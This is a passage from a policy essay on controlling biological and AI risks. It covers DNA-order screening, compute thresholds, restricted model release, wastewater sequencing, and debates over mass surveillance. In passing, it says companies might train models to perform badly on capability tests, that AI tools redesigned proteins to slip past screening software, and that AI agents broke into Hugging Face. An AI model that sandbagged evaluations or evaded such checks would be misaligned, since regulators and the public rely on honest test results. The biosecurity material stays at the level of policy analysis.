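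American government guidance, summarised in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, also covers others in the supply chain. It recommends that resellers verify whoever receives a sequence of concern and that everyone in the chain keep records of such transfers. It asks makers of benchtop synthesisers, desk-sized machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory, to check both their customers and the sequences.

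Checking sequences is cheap because free software can do it. Checking customers has cost more because staff must read publication records, confirm employers and check sanctions lists. IFP cites a study in which a human check cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210, so the human check adds 7 to 20 per cent to the cost of a single order, and the AI-assisted check adds less than 2 per cent.

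Checking DNA orders is a poor investment for the company that pays for it, even when the check is cheap. Nobody is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA, and the benefit of preventing one goes to the public. A company that skips the checks can also win business from competitors that carry them out.

Leading suppliers have voluntarily screened orders for more than a decade through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. According to IFP, several tests have found that screening across the industry is still inadequate. Most of the results are unpublished to avoid exposing particular weaknesses, so outsiders have to take them largely on trust.

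Many suppliers want the government to make screening compulsory. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that their leaders signed an open letter in June 2026 alongside the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Established companies may also benefit from rules that smaller rivals find harder to meet. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator, among the risks.

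### How much coverage is enough

One supplier that doesn't screen can make all the others' screening useless, depending on whether an attacker can identify that supplier and on what happens to an attacker whose order is refused.

Suppose that a fraction c of suppliers screen and that their screening catches a dangerous order with probability e. Each time a supplier catches one, there is a probability r that the attacker is arrested or gives up. Otherwise the attacker picks another supplier at random. Each attempt then succeeds with probability 1 − ce and leads to a further attempt with probability ce(1 − r). Adding up all the possible attempts, the chance that the attacker eventually gets the DNA is

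(1 − ce) / (1 − ce(1 − r)).

The table uses invented values of 0.9 for e and 0.5 for r.

| Suppliers that screen | Attacker chooses blindly | Attacker knows who doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 100% |
| 20% | 90% | 100% |
| 50% | 71% | 100% |
| 80% | 44% | 100% |
| 100% | 18% | 18% |

If r is zero, an attacker who chooses blindly will also eventually succeed, because they can keep trying without risk. Suppliers therefore have to report suspicious orders as well as refuse them.

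The formula simplifies a model that IFP developed with the biosecurity specialist Rocco Casagrande. That model also includes the chance that an attacker is deterred before ordering anything. It gives a similar pattern. Raising coverage from 10 to 20 per cent changes very little, but the benefit grows quickly above 50 or 60 per cent. IFP proposes that by 2030 more than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen and 90 per cent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

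IFP supports partial coverage with the example of LoJack, a hidden transmitter that lets police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted it, although fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a professional thief steals many cars, so a small risk per theft soon adds up, whereas a terrorist might need to get only one order through. Coverage that low also has almost no benefit in IFP's own model.

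Certifying suppliers conflicts with keeping attackers uncertain, because honest buyers need to know which companies are certified. A law that covers every supplier in a country largely avoids this problem.

The 80 per cent target cannot be met without China, because coverage would be only 67 per cent even if every supplier elsewhere screened. Full compliance in China, the United States and the EU would give 69 per cent, so more than a third of the companies elsewhere would also have to screen.

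### The law in late 2026

Screening of DNA orders began as a reaction to the synthesis of poliovirus in 2002. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the first screening software to private groups in the mid-2000s. In May 2006, as Chyba reports, a conference of synthetic biologists at Berkeley called for every DNA company to screen its orders, but twenty years later no US federal law requires them to.

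| Place | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Binding on recipients of federal life-science funding, in full force from October 2027 |
| European Union | Proposed in December 2025 and still under debate in October 2026 |
| United Kingdom | A stated government priority, with no mandate in force by June 2026 |
| China | Leading companies screen voluntarily, with no mandate in force by June 2026 |

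The American government made screening a condition of research funding in 2024, but suppliers only had to declare that they were complying. A year later, an executive order required agencies to revise or replace the 2024 framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline.

*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, describes the new rules. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research may buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, confirm who their customers are and keep records for at least eight years. The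 screening services report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers by trying to get past their checks.

An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to supervise their staff.

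The policy is enforced through federal funding, so it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with both federally and privately funded customers may decide to screen everyone, but one with only privately funded customers has little reason to. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports further objections from American specialists. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the change real progress, but doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomes it, but thinks some key terms are unclear and that it will greatly increase the workload of universities' biosafety officers.

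Two bills in Congress would go further. The Senate bill, S. 3741, would have the Commerce Department require gene suppliers to screen their orders and customers, and would give NIST a place to test new biosecurity tools, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* notes that the bill covers every supplier selling to American customers and provides for audits. A California bill, AB 1864, has similar aims. Gammack would prefer a national law because different rules in each state would be hard to administer and easy to avoid.

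The EU proposal is part of the European Biotech Act, which mainly aims to help the industry grow. Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap* lists new biosecurity safeguards among the act's provisions. When a committee of Austria's upper house discussed the act on 7 October 2026, all parties broadly supported its aims, but the provinces had warned against moving more powers to the European Commission (OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026)).

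The main objection to acting country by country is that countries would adopt screening unevenly. Hopkins replies that screening could spread without a treaty, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to meet American rules. IFP gives one example, a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. One company is weak evidence, but the same process could work in biology more quickly than a treaty.

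Screening appears to be worth its cost if the estimates of pandemic risk are roughly right. IFP cites a British analysis by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, which estimates a benefit of £3.50 for every £1 spent, or a net £150 million a year, implying annual costs of about £60 million. The benefit depends on how likely an attack is and how many attacks screening would prevent, and nobody knows either number well. Screening would still break even if the true benefit were about 29 per cent of the estimate.

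### How long the chokepoint will last

Benchtop synthesisers could move DNA production out of the companies that now screen orders. Few laboratories own one today, but IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* predicts that better chemistry and automation will make them more capable and easier to get. Controls would then have to apply to the machine rather than the order. Chyba describes a 2005 proposal by the Harvard biologist George Church to license every new synthesiser, fit it with an electronic locator and program it to refuse dangerous sequences.

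The American policy of 2026 adopts a version of the last idea. A new machine must refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline work. Machines already in use are exempt. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 also quotes, worries about these older machines because the policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back but doesn't require it. Each year of delay adds more of them, and IFP considers it far easier to build a safeguard into new machines than to add one to thousands already sold.

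Shorter pieces of DNA are another weakness because their purpose is harder to identify than that of whole genes, and up to five times as many companies make them. That could mean supervising about a thousand suppliers instead of 200.

AI may weaken sequence screening, because software that looks for known threats can miss a redesigned one. A study in *Science* discussed by IFP found that AI design tools from about 2023 could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software failed to recognise them. Developers have since updated the software. When researchers redesigned a few harmless proteins in the same way and made them, the proteins did not reliably keep their function. In June 2026, IFP therefore ranked this problem below the more basic problem that many suppliers were not screening at all.

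Five months later, Sentinel Bio was more worried. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) reports that technical advances have made gene-length screening insufficient by itself, and that AI agents may have made many current procedures inadequate unless suppliers update them. Sentinel Bio still expects better tools to solve these problems, but says it would lower screening's priority if screening stopped working. Sentinel Bio has good reason to defend the policy, so this change within five months suggests that estimates of how long the chokepoint will last need revising at least once a year.

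### Whom screening would stop

Screening works best against people who must buy DNA and have no good explanation for wanting it. Amateurs are the clearest case, although most would currently fail at the laboratory work anyway.

Screening DNA orders is more useful against trained individuals than against expert teams, although expert teams are more clearly able to make a dangerous virus. A biologist acting alone may have the skill but no approved project, and a check on the customer could reveal that. An expert team may have a legitimate reason to order a suspicious sequence and an employer who will vouch for it, and states can make their own DNA. The abilities of trained individuals are the least certain of any group's.

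Screening DNA orders will become more valuable if laboratory skill becomes easier to get. If automation lets amateurs do the practical work, buying the DNA may become their main obstacle.

Gronvall points out that people can modify DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch, so screening can't be the only control. Monrad and colleagues report that Sentinel Bio is starting a programme on other chokepoints, including live pathogens, automated laboratories and companies that carry out experiments for others. Those companies will matter more as they take on work that once required the customer's own skill.

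### Compute thresholds and export controls for AI

Chips and data centres are the nearest equivalent in AI to fissile material. Regulators can use them as a control point by setting a compute threshold, which applies rules to any model whose training takes more than a set number of operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10^25 operations. Such a threshold is simple, developers can tell in advance whether it will apply, and small projects avoid the paperwork.

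As algorithms improve, models below any fixed compute threshold can become more capable. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 is above the EU's threshold, while the more capable Kimi K2.5 is below it.

A government can use a computation threshold only to decide which models to examine, and then base its rules on what tests show those models can do, rather than repeatedly lowering the threshold. The EU's AI Act allows this, because the Commission can change the threshold and can designate a model that falls below it.

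Export controls aim to keep advanced chips out of particular countries. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Critics object that chips are still smuggled in, on a large scale through Malaysia if the trade figures are a guide, and that Chinese companies have still produced leading open-weight models. Supporters can reply that those models might have been better, or arrived sooner, with more chips. Export controls also do little directly to stop individuals and small groups, who need only a trained model. They help there only if they delay the release of dangerous open-weight models.

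### Restricted release and open weights

A developer that keeps its model's parameters private can check who its users are and what they ask for, much as DNA screening does. In September 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI would limit access to GPT-6 Astra's most powerful cyber tools. Anthropic similarly restricts Claude Mythos 5.1 while offering Claude Fable 5.1 more widely. These arrangements let defenders use an ability before most attackers can.

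The value of the head start depends on what defenders can do with it. Programmers can fix many software flaws in the four to seven months before open-weight models catch up. But developing a vaccine, then producing and distributing enough of it, usually takes years, so restricting access for a few months helps far less in biology unless the defences already exist.

One developer's restraint also does not bind the others. If a rival publishes an equally capable open-weight model, the restriction hinders honest users with little benefit to anyone else. Restrictions work better when several leading developers adopt them, since there are only a few such companies, but this holds only for the months before others catch up.

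Once a model's parameters are public, the only safeguards left are those built into the model and those outside it. Developers can build one in by leaving dangerous viruses out of the training data, as the team that generated virus genomes did, and this protects every copy of the model. Someone with enough skill and data could undo it by training the model further, but that is harder than downloading a file. DNA screening is an outside safeguard, and it works whichever model an attacker used.

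### Licences, research oversight and publication

Licensing would require a person or laboratory to qualify before using dangerous tools. The main objection is that it would burden thousands of honest researchers, while an insider would pass easily. IFP suggests reducing the burden with a central credential. A researcher who orders from three suppliers must now pass three checks, but with the credential she would pass one and use the result with every supplier and AI platform. The credential could also reveal suspicious activity spread across several companies. But an insider could still get a credential, and a stolen one would be valuable.

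Oversight of high-risk research applies before anyone has created the dangerous knowledge. The case for it rests partly on the fact that researchers can make dangerous discoveries by accident. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that they had unintentionally made a mouse virus lethal to vaccinated mice. Chyba accepts that terrorists would not submit their plans to a review board. But he thinks most terrorist groups would copy published work rather than do original research, so overseeing a few experiments and their publication could prevent some of the worst misuse.

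In July 2026, the United States adopted a policy that bars the government from funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", which broadly means work that could make a biological agent more harmful in specified ways, with serious consequences for society. Some borderline projects can still go ahead after an independent review. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that the policy replaces rules based mainly on lists of pathogens with a broader judgement of risk.

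A list of agents is clear, but it goes out of date and misses agents nobody has thought to include. A judgement of risk can cover new agents, but researchers may find it hard to predict how officials will apply it. Institutions must now assess all proposed and current life-science research, including work that nobody suspects of being dangerous. Jay Bhattacharya, who heads the National Institutes of Health, defends this breadth, arguing that the entire biomedical research enterprise must assess and monitor risks, as quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

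Scientists in poorer countries have particular reason to oppose burdens on medical research, since most deaths from infectious disease happen there. Chyba cites a 2005 African meeting whose participants called it "illegitimate" to address biological weapons without also addressing infectious disease. The best response is to restrict only a small category of research and make decisions quickly, so that ordinary research on disease continues. Whether the American policy does this will depend on how officials interpret "dangerous".

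Limits on research and publication have a mixed record. In the 1930s, Leo Szilard failed to persuade physicists to keep their work on fission secret. In the early 1970s, biologists agreed to restrict their own experiments in combining DNA from different organisms, and Chyba thinks it helped that leading scientific academies supported them from the start. The biologists had to postpone some experiments, whereas Szilard wanted physicists to continue their work but give up publishing the results.

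Secrecy also denies information to the people who develop defences, and a second laboratory may publish the same result. A journal can instead publish a finding but share the details needed to repeat it only with researchers who have a reason to know them. This protects more when the missing steps require tacit knowledge than when they are easy to work out, which is one reason better AI advice could weaken it.

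### Defences for when a control fails

If a control only halves the number of capable actors, and that number doubles every two years, the control gains two years. That delay matters mainly if somebody uses it. IFP presents DNA screening as a way to delay attacks until vaccines, antibody treatments and protective equipment are good enough. Bostrom calls the broader policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones "differential technological development".

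Defences have an advantage over the other options because they can work against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents as well as attacks. Chyba lists five kinds of biological risk (natural disease, state weapons programmes, non-state groups, individual hackers and accidents) and argues that governments should judge any measure by its effect on all of them. A better vaccine factory is useful even if nobody attempts an attack, whereas screening does nothing about natural disease. Gronvall likewise wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals.

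The objection is that defence is slow and an attacker can adapt. Even the Covid-19 vaccination campaign, the fastest in history, left poor countries waiting more than two years for adequate coverage. Chyba notes that defenders have overwhelmingly greater resources but must complete steps the attacker can skip, such as developing and distributing a drug. He feared an endless race in which attackers engineer pathogens to defeat each new treatment.

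Chyba and Greninger looked for "last-move" defences, ones that small groups cannot engineer around. A vaccine against a single strain is a poor candidate because a changed strain may escape it. Physical barriers such as respirators and filtered air look more promising because they block particles regardless of the genes they carry. Finding and isolating patients is also a fairly general defence. Health authorities contained SARS, then a new disease, in 2003 without a vaccine or specific drug, though it was easier to contain than Covid-19.

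A defence counts as a last move if a small group could not defeat it, even if a state with a large programme could. No defence is certain to meet that standard, and equipment protects only people who have it and use it. Governments can test candidate defences against the standard if they are careful about how they do it. Chyba warns that creating new pathogens to study defences can look like a weapons programme to other governments and lead them to start their own.

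### Rules that change with the measurements

The new American screening policy calls for a review at least every four years. If the number of capable actors doubled every two years, it would quadruple in that time. In AI, the computation needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year, so a compute threshold would be about 81 times too high after four years. NTI wants Congress to have the screening rules reviewed every two years, but even over that interval an AI compute threshold would become about nine times too high.

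The rules also need a process for updating them without new legislation. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) proposes that Congress put screening into law, so that a new president cannot easily reverse it, and set up such a process for the technical requirements. This sensibly leaves legislators to decide who must screen and a technical agency such as NIST to decide what to look for.

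A government can go further and tie the next step to a measurement instead of a date. It might require new safeguards when a given share of beginners complete a laboratory task, or when an open-weight model passes a particular test. The measurement has to trigger action early enough for the new rule to take effect. If a rule takes L years to come into force and the cost of an attack halves every h years, the government should start when the cost is still

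2^(L/h)

times the level it considers dangerous.

The American policy will take full effect about 29 months after the executive order that began the process. To allow for a delay that long, the trigger should be set at about 2.3 times the dangerous level if the cost halves every two years, and at about 39 times if it halves every five and a half months, as the cost of training an AI model to a fixed standard seems to. Nobody can set a trigger that far ahead with much confidence, so a government facing the faster decline would do better to write the rule in advance and leave only the decision to activate it for later.

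Triggers can be unreliable. A company that dislikes a rule may train its models to do badly on the test, or a measurement may track something that is no longer the main constraint, as the price of DNA now does. Using several measurements from independent testers makes both problems less likely. Letting an official act on other evidence as well helps when a discovery arrives without a preceding trend.

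The same measurements should also be grounds for ending a rule. If a chokepoint stops working, screening orders or restricting a model still costs honest users money and delays their work, but no longer protects anyone. A law could require the agency in charge to show at each review that the control still stops the people it was meant to stop, and let the control lapse if the agency cannot.

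## Monitoring capabilities, people and outbreaks

Rules that depend on measurements require monitoring. Governments can monitor capabilities (what people could do with a technology), the people who might cause harm, and outbreaks of disease. Monitoring capabilities gives the earliest warning, and monitoring outbreaks gives the latest, because people are already infected by the time an outbreak is detected. Monitoring people raises the most serious objections.

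### Four indicators of capability

A short list of indicators would cover most of what a government needs to know about biology and AI. The triggers in the last column are suggestions, not existing policy.

| Indicator | Who measures it now | How often | Change that should trigger action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the binding requirement | Nobody, for laboratory skill | Never | Price within four times the dangerous level |
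| Share of beginners who complete laboratory work | Hong and colleagues | Once, in 2025 | A rise from 6 to 20 per cent |
| Time from expert to general access | AISI and Epoch AI, for AI models only | Several times since 2025 | A closed model passes a test for a dangerous ability |
| Share of DNA suppliers that screen | No regular public count | Irregularly | Less than 80 per cent by 2030 |

The first indicator matters most, but the available figures for it are poor. Suppliers publish DNA prices, but a lack of skill now stops more people than the price of DNA does. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, put the cost of synthesising a pathogen at under $100,000, but their figure comes from the eight-year-old horsepox work. A government could get a current figure by asking commercial laboratories each year what they would charge to make a harmless virus, because the quotes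 would include skilled labour. The trigger of four times the dangerous level assumes that new rules take four years to come into force and that the price halves every two years.

Researchers could repeat the 2025 trial of beginners every year with the same tasks and the newest models, and give governments the result before publication. In the 2025 trial, nine of 153 people completed the core laboratory work. With so few successes, the true rate could be from about 3 to 11 per cent. If 30 of 150 people succeeded in a later trial, the true rate would probably be between 14 and 27 per cent, and chance alone would be unlikely to explain the rise.

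Written tests are cheap enough to run on every new model. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and in February 2026 the European Commission chose SecureBio to develop tests for the Commission. Scharfman and Strahle report that AI models can now outperform experts on questions about laboratory troubleshooting. But a model's high score does not show that a beginner using it would succeed in the laboratory. A sudden rise in scores is therefore a better reason to run another trial early than to impose a new restriction.

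Open-weight AI models lag behind closed models by four to seven months. This is the time it takes for a capability to go from expert to general access, so preparation should start when the first closed model passes a test for a dangerous capability. Nobody publishes a comparable figure for laboratory techniques, but one possible measure is the time between the first published result and the first commercial kit or service that lets other people repeat it.

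NIST's planned tests of certified suppliers should improve the figures on DNA screening in the United States. The tests will not cover foreign suppliers that never apply for certification, so other governments would have to run similar tests.

### Disease reports and wastewater

Health authorities find most outbreaks through disease reporting. A patient sees a doctor, a laboratory confirms the diagnosis, and the doctor or the laboratory notifies the health department. This starts only when somebody feels ill enough to seek care, and it works badly for a new disease that looks like flu.

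Wastewater testing avoids that wait. Infected people shed viruses into the sewers, sometimes before they have symptoms, and one sample can cover a whole town. Laboratories usually test it with PCR, a method that copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect. PCR is sensitive and fairly cheap, but it detects only what the laboratory chose to look for.

The largest American programme is the National Wastewater Surveillance System, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run since 2020. According to The Independent's *CDC studies show value of nationwide wastewater disease surveillance*, the system covers more than 1,300 treatment sites serving 147 million people and costs about $125 million a year, or 85 cents per person covered.

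Wastewater testing has had encouraging results with measles. In August 2025, wastewater in Mesa County, Colorado, tested positive about a week before doctors confirmed two cases. Officials traced 225 contacts of the two patients and found five more cases. In Oregon, researchers tested stored sewage and found measles from about ten weeks before the first reported case of a 30-case outbreak. Nobody was testing those samples for measles at the time, so the Oregon result shows only what testing could have found.

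PCR can also miss a variant of a virus it is meant to find. EIN Presswire's *CDC report notes challenges of using wastewater detection for measles, other viruses* (2026) reports that the wastewater test failed to detect a measles type that caused 5 to 10 per cent of American cases in 2025. Officials later released an improved procedure.

*The Case for Sustaining Wastewater Surveillance Capabilities in the U.S.* (Nascimento de Lima, Williams and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a wastewater surveillance system would bring a net benefit of nearly $1,500 per person in the first year of a pandemic like Covid-19. The system would cost 85 cents per person a year, so it would pay for itself with one such pandemic a century even if the true benefit were only a seventeenth of the estimate. This margin for error is useful because, as the Brown University Pandemic Center notes, few studies have rigorously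 tested whether wastewater monitoring is cost-effective.

The programme has still struggled to keep its funding. The administration proposed cutting it to about $25 million a year, and the American Society for Microbiology warned that the CDC would have no money for it after 30 September 2026. The CDC was still publishing wastewater data in late November. Days after the United States lost its measles elimination status, a bipartisan group in Congress backed a bill to strengthen wastewater monitoring (The Sumter Item, *U.S. measles outbreak prompts bipartisan call for more wastewater testing*, 2026).

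### Sequencing everything in a sample

Untargeted, or metagenomic, sequencing reads the genetic material in a sample without anyone having to choose in advance which pathogens to look for. Analysts then search the results by computer for known pathogens and for sequences that look new or out of place. This is the most useful method for detecting an engineered virus, because nobody would have a test ready for it.

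SecureBio's *Metagenomics* gives the example of a new mpox variant that began spreading in September 2023. Scientists identified the variant in January 2024, and the first validated PCR test for it appeared in August. SecureBio, which runs sequencing programmes, argues that metagenomic sequencing would have avoided these delays, but this could have worked only where somebody was already sequencing samples.

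The difficulty is that any one virus makes up a tiny fraction of the genetic material in sewage. SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe* describes a way to estimate the cost of finding it. Researchers first estimate R, the fraction of sequencing reads that come from the virus when 1 per cent of people are infected. If a fraction p of people are infected and analysts want to see k reads of the virus, and if its share of the reads rises in proportion to infections, then

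reads needed = k × 0.01 / (R × p).

Suppose that R is one in ten million and k is ten. Finding the virus takes a billion reads when one person in 1,000 is infected, and ten billion when one in 10,000 is. SecureBio's detection team, then called NAO, put the price at under $1,000 per billion pairs of reads, an eighth of its estimate two years earlier. Cheaper sequencing helps defenders directly. If infections double every three days, an eightfold fall in price lets a laboratory find the outbreak nine days earlier for the same money.

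CASPER, an American wastewater network, sequences samples on this principle. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) covers 1,206 samples from 27 sites over two years. By March 2026 the network had detected measles 21 times, according to SecureBio (2026), including what appeared to be a single case among more than a million people. SecureBio cautions that nobody yet knows how many cases the network missed. At one site it found a mumps vaccine strain not used in the United States, probably from a traveller recently vaccinated abroad. AI models now do the first check of suspicious sequences, which has cut the work for human reviewers by about 80 per cent.

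In *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering*, Matus and Harrison (2026) describe another trial, in which their company, Biobot, monitored 14 sites serving roughly 14 million people during the 2026 World Cup. The company sequenced 579 samples in ten weeks and found 133 viral species relevant to human health, including measles and mpox, but no Ebola. Biobot's method picks out more than 3,000 known viruses, so it is much broader than PCR but could miss a virus unlike any of them.

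These programmes are small compared with the CDC's 1,300 sites. In its 2027 budget request, the CDC proposed a "Biothreat Radar" that would include metagenomic monitoring at ports of entry. Grimm, in *Policy*, describes a design for a much larger American detection system that would cost $52 million a year, less than half as much as the existing wastewater programme. The UK Health Security Agency has started a programme to develop wastewater methods for detecting a range of emerging pathogens (UKHSA, 2025).

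### What earlier detection is worth

If infections double every d days, an outbreak found t days earlier has 2^(t/d) times fewer infections. With a doubling time of three days, two weeks' extra warning makes the outbreak about 25 times smaller, so health officials would face, for example, 1,000 infections instead of 25,000. If each patient had as many contacts as the first two in Colorado, officials would have to trace about 110,000 people instead of 2.8 million. With a doubling time of ten days, the same two weeks would make the outbreak only 2.6 times smaller.

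Laboratory delays matter for the same reason. CASPER's fastest result up to March 2026 took seven days from collecting the sample to notifying health officials, and SecureBio hopes to cut this to three days. That would make a fast-spreading outbreak about 2.5 times smaller when officials hear of it, and Biothreat Radar's proposed 24-hour turnaround would make it four times smaller.

Saving time helps little if officials do not know what to do with a result. Biobot reported worrying detections to its partners in under 12 hours on average, but health departments then asked how much they could trust a faint signal and what they should tell the public. The Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026) quotes an interviewee who thinks the technology is ahead of health departments' ability to manage it.

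Officials also need to decide in advance what level of a virus should raise an alarm. Truthout's *CDC Maps Are Downplaying the Current Surge in COVID-19 Infections* (2026) reports that the CDC raised its threshold for "high" Covid-19 activity in wastewater by more than 75 per cent between 2024 and 2026, without announcing the changes beforehand. Truthout is a critical outlet, and the CDC has given technical reasons for the changes. But a threshold that an agency can change without notice during a surge is a poor trigger, whether it concerns a virus or an AI model. Governments should publish each trigger together with the procedure for changing it.

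### One dangerous person in 180,000

Outbreak monitoring also produces false alarms. During the World Cup, Biobot found rubella at one site, but the evidence pointed to a nearby research facility rather than an infection. Mistaking the finding for an infection would have led to little more than further laboratory work, whereas a person who is wrongly flagged can lose her career or her freedom.

Such false alarms are hard to avoid because very few people plan mass murder. Suppose all of the roughly 180,000 researchers in Sotos's count could cause a catastrophe and one of them is planning to. A test that wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent people would produce about 1,800 false alarms. If it also has a 90 per cent chance of catching the plotter, each flagged person has about a one in 2,000 chance of being guilty.

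A second test with the same error rates, given only to those flagged by the first, would still flag about 18 innocent people and would lower the chance of catching the plotter to 81 per cent. These figures assume that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. An innocent scientist who works alone at night on dangerous viruses might be flagged by both for the same reason.

Repeating the test every year makes the problem worse. If the errors are independent from year to year, the test will flag almost 10 per cent of innocent researchers, or about 17,000 people, at least once in ten years. If the errors always fall on the same people, fewer researchers are affected, but they come under suspicion every year.

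### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

Bostrom argues that only very extensive surveillance could protect the world against every "easy nukes" technology. Neither controls on materials nor the threat of punishment would be enough, so states would have to detect and stop anyone who began preparing an attack.

To show what such monitoring might require, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software interprets the recordings, and officers review anything suspicious. He suggests that if this cost about $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of global GDP. The $140 figure is about 165 times what the CDC's wastewater programme costs per person covered.

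Bostrom doesn't recommend building the system now. The strength of his argument depends on how likely the vulnerable world hypothesis is to be true, and he leaves open whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. The system could work only if preparations took long enough to interrupt and looked different from innocent activity. If one release could kill billions, every country would have to take part. He also wants safeguards, such as requiring permission from several independent bodies before the system can operate, and showing officials only the information they need.

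His strongest point is that a surveillance system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond. One answer is to build the system in advance and hold it in reserve, but he accepts that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a later government switches it on.

Bostrom thinks that after terrorists had destroyed a few cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The test of researchers would flag about 1,800 innocent people along with one plotter, so even that public might reject it. To flag only a hundred, it would have to be wrong about no more than roughly one in every 1,800 innocent people it checked.

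Biology also fits his conditions poorly. Camera footage from a laboratory might not show whether someone is preparing an attack or developing a vaccine, because much of the work looks the same. Tags on people would also not reveal the plans of AI agents like those that broke into Hugging Face.

### Objections from Hanson and Ćirković

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the danger is growing, writing in his Overcoming Bias post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that he has yet to see a data series in which small groups become more destructive over time. He quotes the philosopher Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage small actors do. Sandberg found that weapons had become far more lethal, but that heavier weapons needed large support teams and that a nuclear weapon and an AK-47 were about equally lethal per dollar.

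Computer worms are a partial exception, because the ILOVEYOU worm may have done hundreds of times as much damage as the Morris worm. But two worms are too few to show a trend, and the damage was economic. Hanson's objection is a good reason not to treat the growth in the number of capable actors as established. It does not show that capabilities have stopped growing, because a threshold can fall a long way before anybody crosses it. Measuring capabilities regularly would provide some of the data he asks for.

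Hanson also warns that "bad cases make bad law". People can use extreme but unlikely scenarios to argue for either more or less government power, and such scenarios are hard to weigh against each other. He thinks Bostrom should have looked for new dangers of stronger governance as well as new benefits. This criticism is fair if people use the paper to set policy, though Bostrom acknowledges that he leaves out most of the dangers.

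Surveillance might also create some of the people it is meant to stop. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that expanding surveillance could lead to creeping totalitarianism, which would radicalise more people and so require still more surveillance. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after being persecuted in China's Cultural Revolution. He presents the argument as an addition to Bostrom's, not a refutation.

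The mechanism is plausible, but a novel cannot show how large the effect is. If surveillance stopped 90 per cent of plots, the number of plotters would have to grow tenfold before as many plots succeeded as before surveillance began. If it stopped half of them, the number would only have to double. Nobody has good estimates of the share of plots that surveillance would stop or of how much the number of plotters would grow.

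The risk of totalitarianism doesn't depend on radicalisation, however. Bostrom acknowledges that better surveillance could help despots prevent rebellion, but argues that a careful system built in calm times might forestall a worse one built in a panic. That is possible, but the system's safeguards would have to hold under every later government, and the technology that justified it might never appear. These seem sufficient reasons not to build it while the danger from that technology remains hypothetical.

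Nielsen is also wary of Bostrom's remedy but asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with strong guarantees that it protects liberty while it detects catastrophic threats. He sees room for improvement because most existing systems have little outside oversight and rarely divide the work among bodies with different motives. The idea is still a research question, since he has not yet proposed a design that governments could adopt.

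### Monitoring that avoids most of these objections

Wastewater monitoring avoids most of the objections because it doesn't have to identify anyone. A sample from a million people may reveal one infection without showing who has it. Privacy is weaker when a site serves few people, and the samples can be used for other purposes; Biobot, for example, also tests wastewater for opioids. A law could set a minimum population for each site and bar the police from using the results.

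Checks on DNA orders involve named people, but they begin when someone places an order, which most people never do. The checks pose little risk to most buyers as long as companies delete records they no longer need.

Bostrom suggests other partial measures, including tracking key equipment, background checks for staff in certain laboratories and better protection for whistleblowers. Suppose a government checks only 2,000 people who work with the most dangerous pathogens. A test that wrongly flags 1 per cent of them produces 20 false alarms, few enough for a panel to interview each person before anyone loses a job. But if plotters are spread evenly among 180,000 capable people, the check covers only one in 90 plotters. The check is worthwhile if danger is concentrated in those laboratories. Whistleblowers' reports may be right more often, because a colleague has usually seen something specific.

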